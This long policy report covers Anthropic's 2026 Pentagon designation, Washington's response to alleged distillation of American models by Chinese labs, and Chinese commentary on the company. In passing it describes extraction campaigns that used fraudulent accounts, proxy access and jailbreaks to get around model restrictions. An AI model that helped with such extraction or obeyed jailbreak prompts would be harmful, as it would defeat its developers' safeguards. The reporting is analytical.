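The outcome is also in tension with the Hesai ruling, in which the same court had criticized the Pentagon five weeks earlier for deciding before a company could respond. But the cases involved different laws, and the 2018 act has an exception for emergencies. By September the Pentagon had also reconsidered Anthropic's designation and kept it, which may have made the lack of an earlier hearing seem less important.

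Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed with the decision. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

### What the rulings left in place

Both decisions can stand because they concern different laws. Michael has insisted that the designation stands, and the one under the 2018 act does. It bars Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and bars contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business, so contractors can use Claude for their other customers and civilian agencies don't have to obey Trump's order to drop it.

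That protection is incomplete. The 2018 act created a council of federal agencies to manage supply chain risks, and Anthropic warned in its brief that a Pentagon designation could lead the council to exclude the company from the whole government. Anthropic could then lose much of what it had won in San Francisco, although the council would have to follow its own procedures.

The Pentagon, meanwhile, told the BBC for a report published on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses to help find targets. This was roughly on schedule, since the 180-day deadline for removing them had run out at the beginning of September. The military therefore kept Claude for most of the period when its lawyers were describing Anthropic as a danger to military systems.

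The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude without the designation. Even Anthropic's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the department was free to choose its contractors. The designation mattered more for the contractors, who could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work, and for Anthropic's reputation. According to Defense News, Anthropic said the damage to its reputation came just before its planned public offering.

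### Mythos and Fable

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced a project to use that model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, which includes finding weaknesses in software before attackers do. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, in talks Anthropic called "productive and constructive."

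The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so if the reports were right, one agency in the department was starting to use an Anthropic model while the rest of the department was under orders to remove Anthropic's models.

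Lin treated these dealings as evidence that the government did not believe Anthropic might poison its software. The government could have answered that looking for bugs is less dangerous than helping to plan military strikes, and that it would be foolish to ignore a model that can find holes in government networks. But its lawyers offered no evidence to explain the difference, and Hegseth's designation had covered all of Anthropic's products. It would also be risky to let a company that wanted to harm American security search government software for weaknesses.

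In June the government issued an export-control order on Fable, another model from Anthropic, which had campaigned for years for export controls on chips. The order suggests that officials thought Anthropic's work was worth protecting from foreign rivals and worried about who else might get its models, as the company itself had in February. Officials may still have distrusted Anthropic, because a government can want to keep a product from China without wanting to buy it.

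The usefulness of Mythos explains the interest in it more simply than the accusation against the Chinese labs does. The White House resumed talks with Anthropic, at least publicly, within two weeks of learning what the model could do for cybersecurity. The accusation had brought no visible change in how the Pentagon treated Anthropic, and none of these events shows that it had improved the company's standing.

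### Did Washington treat DeepSeek better?

In the days after Hegseth's 27 February post, several analysts compared Anthropic's treatment with that of the Chinese labs it had accused. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* noted that the Pentagon had not designated DeepSeek a supply chain risk, despite the lab's ties to China. Brexton Pham of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald told Axios that the government was villainizing Anthropic "in a way that these Chinese open source labs aren't". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared a chilling effect on innovation that would leave an opening for Chinese labs.

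More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned in a court brief supporting Anthropic that punishing a leading American lab would damage the country's competitiveness in AI, according to Fortune (2026). Their support is more persuasive because they worked for Anthropic's rivals, although they may also have worried that their own employers could be punished next.

The comparison is fair, but only for the label. Congress wrote the 2018 act with Chinese companies in mind, and DeepSeek stores its users' data on servers in China, where the Chinese government can demand it. The law does not seem to fit an American company with Top Secret clearances better than it fits DeepSeek.

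But the military didn't trust DeepSeek either. Axios acknowledged that the Navy had banned DeepSeek, and that the Pentagon did the same after finding that employees were using the chatbot on work computers. These bans were already in place when Claude was helping with the war in Iran. DeepSeek also wasn't a Pentagon supplier, so the department had no contract to cancel and much less reason to worry about depending on it.

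Axios replied that a designation goes further than a ban because it forces other companies to cut ties with the supplier. That was a reasonable reading of Hegseth's post, which forbade contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but it overstates what survived in court. The remaining designation affects only contractors' work for the Pentagon, and they can still use Claude elsewhere, so the two companies' treatment differs less than it seemed to in early March.

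The claim that Chinese labs would gain commercially is also uncertain. DeepSeek's American downloads rose 20% in one day after OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal, according to the research company Sensor Tower, but some of those users may have been leaving ChatGPT in protest. American startups were already choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, and Airbnb used them for the same reason.

Cole McFaul, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that the break with Anthropic would leave the government unable to use some of the best American models and would waste the experience the military had gained with Claude. This is a stronger criticism, and it doesn't depend on how Washington treated DeepSeek. The reported rush to deploy Mythos a few weeks later suggests that some agencies had reached a similar conclusion.

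## Did Washington act on the accusation against the Chinese labs?

Washington accepted Anthropic's accusation within two months but had done little about it by the autumn. In April the White House accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to punish them. By mid-October the government had not added any lab to its trade blacklist for distillation, and in mid-November the bill still wasn't law. Meanwhile, the government had used its export-control powers against Anthropic.

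### Spring in Congress

The congressional committees that deal with China and security readily took up the subject. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation from China on their platforms, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. On 16 April the House Select Committee on China published an investigation of how China acquires AI technology. Judging by the title of its *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), the committee treated distillation and smuggled chips as parts of one problem, as Anthropic had in February.

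Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark privately briefed the House Homeland Security Committee during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. They mostly discussed distillation and export controls, according to Briefly's *Anthropic meets with House Homeland Security behind closed doors*, a summary of an Axios story. Several people described the tone as "friendly", and two said the Pentagon dispute was not a central focus. Committee spokesperson Anna Holland said the committee had moved such roundtables behind closed doors "to allow for more substantive discussions". The privacy probably also suited Republican members, who could hear Anthropic's evidence on China without appearing publicly with a company that Trump had told every agency to stop using.

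On 29 April that committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and John Moolenaar of the China committee opened a joint investigation into the growing use of Chinese AI models. The examples in the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), are the three labs in Anthropic's post (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) and Alibaba, which Anthropic accused six weeks later.

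### The White House memo

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memorandum on distillation. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he conceded that the resulting models don't fully reproduce the originals, though they can do about as well on some benchmarks at lower cost. His assessment is closer to the research on distillation than Anthropic's claim that the labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

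Kratsios committed the government to telling American AI companies what it knew about the campaigns, helping them coordinate their defenses, working with them on best practices, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Only the last commitment could directly harm a Chinese lab, and he had not promised any particular penalty.

Kratsios also changed the safety argument. Anthropic had warned that distilled models would lose their protections against bioweapons and cyberattacks. Kratsios wrote that the campaigns let foreign actors strip out security protocols and mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The concern about neutrality came from the administration, which had often accused Anthropic of being ideological.

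A day later, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats in a cable to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three labs Anthropic had named in February. It also sent a formal message to Beijing. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which describes the cable, notes that the public debate still relied on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that nobody had shown how central distillation was to any particular lab.

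The White House memo left out Anthropic's main request, which was to keep advanced chips away from China. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Washington think tank IAPS, urged the White House to add a chip policy and specific ways to hold the labs accountable. The timing made that difficult because Trump was preparing for a trip to Beijing in May, where Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) expected him to seek economic concessions. A vague threat was useful before the trip because he could offer to drop it. Moolenaar still welcomed the White House memo and promised, in a statement from the House Select Committee on China, to keep working on export controls and a law against distillation.

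### What the House bill would do

Moolenaar and fellow Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, 51 days after Anthropic's post. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, targets "model extraction attacks", which it defines as extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission to build or improve another model. To meet the definition, the attacker must also get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of service that forbid such training. The bill also covers resellers that knowingly give Chinese or Russian companies accounts they couldn't otherwise get.

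API traffic rarely shows why a customer wants the answers, so the bill lets officials infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, how narrowly they target particular skills, whether many accounts act together, and whether the timing fits another model's development. Anthropic had offered almost the same kinds of evidence in February, including the match with MiniMax's roadmap. This suggests that its disclosure influenced the drafting, although OpenAI had also described disguised access and resellers. Officials could also infer the wrong purpose, since a lab whose engineers all use Claude to write code in the weeks before a release would fit much of the description.

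The bill has four main steps, and they would treat the campaigns Anthropic described in February quite differently.

| Step | Deadline after the bill becomes law | Does it cover the February campaigns? |
|---|---|---|
| The State Department and other agencies identify attackers and resellers | 180 days | Yes |
| The State Department publishes a list of attackers | None given | Only attacks "in the past year" |
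| Officials vote on adding attackers to the Entity List | 210 days | No, only attacks after the first assessment |
| The president may freeze attackers' assets | None, optional | Yes |

Americans need a license to supply controlled technology to foreign companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. As introduced, the bill required a vote on listing a company only if it distilled American models after the first assessment. The delay gives labs a reason to stop, but it also means that earlier distillation wouldn't require a vote. If the bill became law in January 2027 and officials took the full 180 days to complete the assessment, every campaign that Anthropic had reported by June 2026 would be more than a year old by then and might not even appear on the public list. The committee amended the bill before approving it, so some of these details may have changed.

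The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 if Congress provides the money. Just Security thought Congress might add it to the annual defense bill. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Washington in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to pass the distillation bill and put the labs on the Entity List.

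In October, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides sponsored a second, much milder House bill. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models.

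Harrigan told Johnson he feared that China was choosing to stay six to 12 months behind. He said China could copy American models for "5 to 10% of the spend" and then overtake the United States if the American AI market faltered. His figure implies that distillation makes a model ten to twenty times cheaper, which looks too high compared with Epoch AI's tentative estimate of a severalfold saving in computing power.

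### The Alibaba letter

Anthropic made its next big accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a news report carried by Euronext. It warned that distillation could help China match the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model sooner.

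That is about 1.7 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined, from roughly the same number of accounts. Each account averaged about 1,150 requests over 45 days, or 26 a day. If the figures are right, neither Washington's warnings nor the tighter sign-up checks Anthropic had described in February stopped a large campaign. The campaign started on the day the House committee approved its bill and continued for six weeks after Kratsios's memo.

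The evidence was the same kind as in February. Anthropic gave exact dates this time, which makes the claim easier for Alibaba to check against its own records, but outsiders had only Anthropic's count. Anthropic also described those responsible more loosely, as "operators affiliated with" Alibaba. In DeepSeek's case, it had said it traced requests to particular researchers.

Anthropic asked Congress for tighter limits on China's access to American computing power, and for clearer antitrust rules so that AI labs could tell each other about distillation, according to RANE (2026). A reseller that Anthropic bans can take its customers to OpenAI, and the two companies could catch it faster by sharing information about its accounts. But they are competitors, and their lawyers worry about what antitrust law lets them share. Just Security pointed to a precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department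 and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing information on cyber threats need not break antitrust law. Kratsios had promised in April to help companies coordinate, but Anthropic's request suggests that they still lacked a similar assurance in June.

The letter also exposed a gap in the law. A lab that collects Claude's answers imports no chips or model weights, and according to Osmonbekov's Fortune article *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026), current export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorized distillation.

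### An export order against Anthropic

On 12 June, two days after the date on the letter, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's new Fable 5 model. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from the public because it was so good at finding security holes. Semafor could not determine which organization had gained access to Mythos or how the White House had found out. The article also noted that China might try to distill the model as well as use it.

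eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* draws attention to the two-day gap, but there is no public evidence that the letter prompted the order. Semafor's account gives a separate reason for it. Still, Anthropic had spent months telling officials that China would copy its models if it could reach them, and some officials may have taken this as an argument for controlling Anthropic's models more tightly.

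On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration to explain the order and say whether other AI companies should expect the same, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). In August a group of senators complained in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable" approach gave buyers more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models. A business can't easily build on a model that the government might suddenly restrict, but no one can switch off a Chinese model once the business has downloaded its weights.

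### Kimi K3 and Kratsios's accusation

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which alarmed Washington much more than any earlier Chinese model that year. Arena, a service that ranks AI models, put it ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for front-end coding. In Arena's general text ranking, it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July.

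Seth (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company was already campaigning for tighter export controls that week and arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. On 22 July Kratsios gave this argument official support by writing on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

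The post gives no figures and doesn't explain how the government knew. The release dates also limit how much Fable can have contributed to K3. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most six and a half weeks to collect answers and train on them. That is enough time for some late fine-tuning of the kind Anthropic had described in February, but far too little to explain most of what K3 can do, unless Moonshot had access to Fable before its release. Kratsios claimed only that Moonshot used Fable in developing K3, which may well be true. SiliconANGLE went further, describing the technique as a way to "essentially pirate" Anthropic's most powerful models.

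The release of K3 made the discussion of penalties in Washington much more urgent. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) said the release had compressed a year of unsettled arguments about AI policy into a single news cycle. American officials soon threatened investigations and sanctions, which China's Commerce Ministry rejected, according to CSET's translation.

### The September advisory

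In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the three labs in Anthropic's post. They said the campaigns had targeted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to The Next Web, the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop quoted them describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

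The agencies' totals are vaguer than Anthropic's. CyberInsider reports "billions of tokens and millions of requests" for all the companies and all the targets since late 2024. Anthropic alone had counted about 45 million exchanges in its two disclosures, or about 45 billion tokens at a modest 1,000 tokens each. The agencies' figures are consistent with that but too imprecise to confirm it. The advisory is more useful for including three other American developers and for dating the activity to late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure.

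In October Anthropic reported further industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude and described new defenses. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it had stopped customers from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning systematically, and had separated its models from each other more strictly. Zhou also found that the executive branch still had no comprehensive policy on distillation.

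Garbarino and Moolenaar's committees finished their investigation on 20 November. In their joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. They had obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Such documents can show only how American companies use Chinese models. The committees cited the September advisory as evidence of how the Chinese labs trained those models, and they had also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers. Some of that evidence may have originated with Anthropic. The classified material could be a separate source, but the public can't check it.

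The committees recommended penalizing "illicit extraction", which suggests they thought the government had not yet done enough. Their own report gives a reason to doubt that the Entity List would be enough. Zhipu was already on it, yet in September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, but it didn't stop the company from coming close to a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier.

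### The military argument

An earlier Just Security article argued that the main reason for the government to act was to keep American capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which can draw on civilian technology under Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion". Commercial losses alone would not justify such a large response.

The Chinese research papers that the Jamestown Foundation examined show military interest in distillation but don't prove that any unit uses a distilled model in the field. News coverage in early August made the danger sound immediate. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) covered a report that China was using distilled American models for military AI, and TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* said OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools were among those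 affected.

The House committees devoted an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. They also warned about attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are a good example of the danger of capable open-weight models, but they don't show that the Chinese military was involved or that distillation gave the model the skills it needed.

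### How much was Anthropic's doing?

Washington had heard accusations of distillation by Chinese labs before Anthropic made its own. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. OpenAI and Google had also warned about distillation before Anthropic. When Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified to the China committee on 16 April, he cited Anthropic together with Google, xAI and a 2025 House report. Kratsios would probably have had enough to write his April memo even if Anthropic had published nothing.

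Anthropic mostly contributed detail. OpenAI's February memo focused on DeepSeek, and Google named no lab, while Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and gave the number of exchanges and accounts. The clearest sign of Anthropic's influence is the State Department's list in April, followed by the wording of the House bill. Anthropic's Alibaba letter may have similarly influenced the September advisory, but the agencies probably had their own information by then, since they also named two companies that Anthropic had not accused in either disclosure.

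K3 probably did more than Anthropic's accusation to raise the pressure over the summer. Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February, and Kratsios's public accusation came six days after K3's release. Officials could easily put off dealing with a table of suspicious accounts, but they could see for themselves that a cheap Chinese model was beating American ones. K3 didn't prove that Moonshot had copied anything, and it may even have strengthened the distillation theory unfairly, because people who believed that American labs were far ahead needed some way to explain its performance.

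### The case against a crackdown

Sacks believed that DeepSeek had distilled American models but still distrusted new controls. After K3's release he warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He was talking about AI regulation in general, but his suspicion that companies shape the rules to suit themselves fits this case. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quotes another critic, who said that American AI executives would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. Anthropic would benefit from any measure that kept K3 off the American market, whether or not Moonshot had copied Fable. That is a good reason to want evidence from someone other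 than Anthropic, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

American AI companies are also awkward victims, because writers, artists and news organizations are suing them for training models on their work without permission or payment. Johnson's (2026) report on Kratsios's accusation, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, called attention to the unsettled question of who owns the data in AI systems. The House bill mostly avoids that question by punishing fake accounts and broken contracts. This makes the bill easier to defend legally, but it won't satisfy authors who never had a contract with Anthropic.

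The practical objections are probably the most serious. Industry groups warned that the House bill would burden cloud companies by making them check whether their customers had ties to the listed labs. Asset freezes could go further and endanger American products built on Chinese open-weight models. The House committees found that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted. Punishing one lab might not contain the damage, because other Chinese labs can learn from its published methods and weights. Zhou expected Washington to favor technical defenses, bans on government purchases and support for American open-weight models over a general ban.

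### Anthropic as witness and as supplier

Congress largely kept Anthropic's evidence on China separate from the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Clark got a friendly hearing, and the Alibaba letter went to senators from both parties. Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute used Anthropic's findings in his testimony, while his colleague there, Joel Thayer, backed the government against the company in court. In February, Trump attacked Anthropic for trying to make the military obey its terms of service. Less than two months later, the House committee voted unanimously for a bill that could bring sanctions on Chinese labs for breaking similar terms.

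In June Trump signed a national security memorandum that addressed both Anthropic's complaint about China and the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. It ordered agencies to protect advanced American models from Chinese distillation. It also barred vendors from disabling or changing, without the government's approval, any AI system that the military depends on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

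The administration also used Anthropic's account of the problem without adopting its solution. Trump had already decided in December to sell H200 chips to China, before the Pentagon dispute became public, so the blacklisting does not explain this. The export order on Fable is better evidence that officials doubted Anthropic's ability to protect its own technology. That doubt was reasonable, because the company had reported two very large breaches of its access rules in four months.

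The NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, helped write the September advisory on companies that were taking capabilities from Claude. Seventeen days later, the department won its case in the D.C. Circuit to keep Claude out of its contractors' military work.

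## How was Anthropic seen in China?

Many Chinese commentators called Anthropic a hypocrite when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, and enjoyed watching the US government turn on the company a few days later. But some state media and scholars took Anthropic's side against the Pentagon. By the summer, Chinese newspapers, scholars and officials had become much more hostile. Anthropic was by then asking Washington for tougher measures against Chinese labs, and the US government had taken up its accusations.

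### Old grievances

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies. It already refused to sell Claude in China, so the new rule mainly affected Chinese-owned businesses abroad. ChinaTalk gives the rule as one reason Chinese internet users had little sympathy for Anthropic in February. They also knew it had labeled China an enemy state in internal documents and had lobbied harder than any other American AI company to limit Chinese firms' access to computing power. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026), a survey by a Washington think tank, cites Amodei's remark about North Korea and nuclear weapons as an example of the language Chinese commentators blamed for turning AI into a security issue.

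The ban on Chinese-controlled companies doesn't seem to have stopped them from using Claude, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, a Chinese business article from late February, was hostile to the company but still called Claude a "top-tier" programming model. Anthropic's product releases that month had also set off a fall in software shares, with IBM losing 13%, and earned the company the Chinese nickname "AI Thanos", after the Marvel villain who wipes out half of all living things.

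Much of the evidence on Chinese commentary comes from English-language surveys by ChinaTalk and the Atlantic Council. Neither gives the number of articles it drew on, so the surveys show which arguments people made but not how common each one was, and there is no polling to check them against. ChinaTalk describes the mood on mainland social media as ironic but quotes no individual posts. Censorship also limits what the Chinese press can print, so a columnist who thought Anthropic was right about DeepSeek, or that American chip controls were reasonable, would have had trouble publishing that view.

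### Beijing's first replies

Anthropic announced its accusation at about 2:15 a.m. on 24 February, Beijing time. Later that day, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning to comment. She answered, "I'm not familiar with that," according to the ministry's official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026). She had given Reuters almost the same answer about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, but had added that China's position on American chip exports was well known. The ministry seems not to have had a position on distillation yet.

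When Chinese officials talked about the Pentagon's use of AI, they criticized the American military but not Anthropic. In early March, a reporter asked Mao about reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automatically searching China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses. She called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

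On 11 March, Defense Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin answered a question about the Pentagon's demand that technology companies let it use AI without restrictions. He said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies could bring about the disaster shown in the film *The Terminator*. The ministry published his answer in Chinese and English. The Chinese title, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, calls for people to stay in charge of military AI so that it doesn't get out of control. Jiang did not name Anthropic, but Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* covered his remarks together with the company's blacklisting, so foreign readers could easily connect the two.

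Jiang's position sounds close to Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons, especially in the English text, which says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text says only that humans should stay in charge of military uses of AI. This is a much looser commitment, and it does not cover whether a Chinese company could refuse its own army.

### State media

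Two state publications presented Anthropic quite favorably. In the *China Daily* article *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, Yang (2026) wrote of the company's "principled stance" and noted that Claude had topped Apple's App Store after the ban. Yang quoted Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai, who shared Amodei's view that models like Claude were too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the newspaper that if companies were punished for keeping their guardrails, the rest of the industry would learn to put contracts first.

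A month later, *AI Crossroads* (Wang, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, called the red lines an expression of "corporate responsibility". Wang, who works at the Shanghai Institute of American Studies, blamed the dispute on American "technological hegemony", a standard Chinese phrase for using a lead in technology to dominate other countries.

Neither article mentions that Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of distillation, or that it refused to serve Chinese companies. Leaving this out made it much easier to present Anthropic as a victim of the US government. Both articles also appeared in English-language publications for foreign readers, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wanted the rest of the world to think than of what people in China were reading.

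The Chinese-language press was less sympathetic. The Atlantic Council found outlets noting "with glee" that Washington had invoked national security against a company that had long warned it about Chinese AI. One outlet saw "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". ChinaTalk reported that The Paper, a state-affiliated news site in Shanghai, treated the dispute mainly as a fight between Silicon Valley and Washington and pointed out that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

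### "The thief crying thief"

Commercial outlets and commentary sites had more to say about distillation. They most often called Anthropic's accusation 贼喊捉贼, "the thief crying thief". Guanxin, a column on the nationalist news site Guancha, argued that Anthropic had trained its models on internet data scraped without permission and had then described Chinese companies' use of Claude as a foreign attack that needed a government response. The business site 36Kr also linked Anthropic's post to the company's talks with the Pentagon.

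Deep News set out the charge in more detail, pointing to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors after downloading more than seven million pirated books. It also quoted Elon Musk, who had asked how the labs dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers. Musk was useful to Chinese writers because he was a famous American who agreed with them, though he owns one of Anthropic's competitors.

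The article also made the legal argument that distillation is more like reverse engineering than theft, because it transfers the way a model works without copying its data. That might help a lab defend itself against a copyright claim, but it doesn't explain why anyone needed thousands of fraudulent accounts, which were a large part of Anthropic's complaint.

Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded, and Deep News suggested that they preferred to answer with their results. MiniMax's new M2.5 model had scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and it cost a twentieth as much. Deep News took this as proof of Chinese engineering ability, but anyone who believed Anthropic could equally take the near-identical scores as a sign that MiniMax had learned from Claude.

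### The Huawei label and the split with Silicon Valley

Anthropic's Chinese critics had an even better joke to make after Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk. ChinaTalk thought Anthropic had done more than any other Western AI company to present China as a threat, and now it had a label that people associated with Huawei. American journalists made the same connection, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026), although Anthropic's lawyers knew of no earlier designation under the 2018 act.

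ChinaTalk also found the Pentagon's demands ironic. American officials had warned for years that China would use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and now they were threatening an American company because it wouldn't allow those uses. Chinese readers could conclude that Washington's talk of democratic AI was more about staying ahead than about principle.

TMTPost, a Chinese business and technology site, wrote that the power struggle between Washington and Silicon Valley had become open war, and that idealists like Anthropic were "destined to be under the wheels of power". It has proved more right about Anthropic than about Silicon Valley. Anthropic was badly hurt, if not crushed, but most of the industry came to work more closely with the military than before. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon, and on 1 May the department announced agreements with eight technology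 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to run AI on its classified networks.

Many Chinese observers believed that their country had settled this question years ago, because Chinese AI companies had never pretended they could set limits on military use. But some questions about autonomous weapons remained unsettled. ChinaTalk quotes a February 2025 article in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, in which the scholar Zhu Qichao asked who should answer for an AI system's mistakes in war. Amodei had raised the same problem with CBS News. ChinaTalk takes the article's prominent placement as a sign that Chinese leaders still considered the matter open.

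Xinzhi Observatory, another Guancha column, had the most generous interpretation of Anthropic. It argued that Amodei worried about powerful AI in anyone's hands, so his company "draws red lines in both directions", against Chinese labs that distill Claude and against a military that wants it without limits. Xinzhi accepted that Anthropic had joined America's campaign against Chinese technology, but thought the company mainly feared the spread of dangerous capabilities and was not hostile to any particular country. This interpretation explains the red lines fairly well but is harder to reconcile with the September 2025 ban, which excluded companies because of who owned them, whatever they planned to do with Claude.

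The two Guancha columns reached quite different conclusions. Chinese opinions of Anthropic varied despite censorship and nationalism, although nobody in ChinaTalk's survey defended the company's distillation accusation.

### Did Anthropic make the case for open-weight models?

Guanxin also noted Anthropic's claim that it had traced requests to individual researchers at Chinese labs. It said this made the company "the most powerful advertisement for open-source AI". It argued that a company selling access to a closed model can watch its customers, judge them and cut them off whenever it likes, and call all of this security. In Guanxin's view, nobody should trust such a company, and the alternative is a model whose weights anyone can download.

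ChinaTalk called the argument "a bit presumptuous". Companies that publish their weights usually also sell access through an API, and they can see as much of those customers' work as Anthropic can of its own. DeepSeek, for example, receives every prompt sent through its own service. But ChinaTalk thought Guanxin might have meant something else, since customers can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending the developer any prompts.

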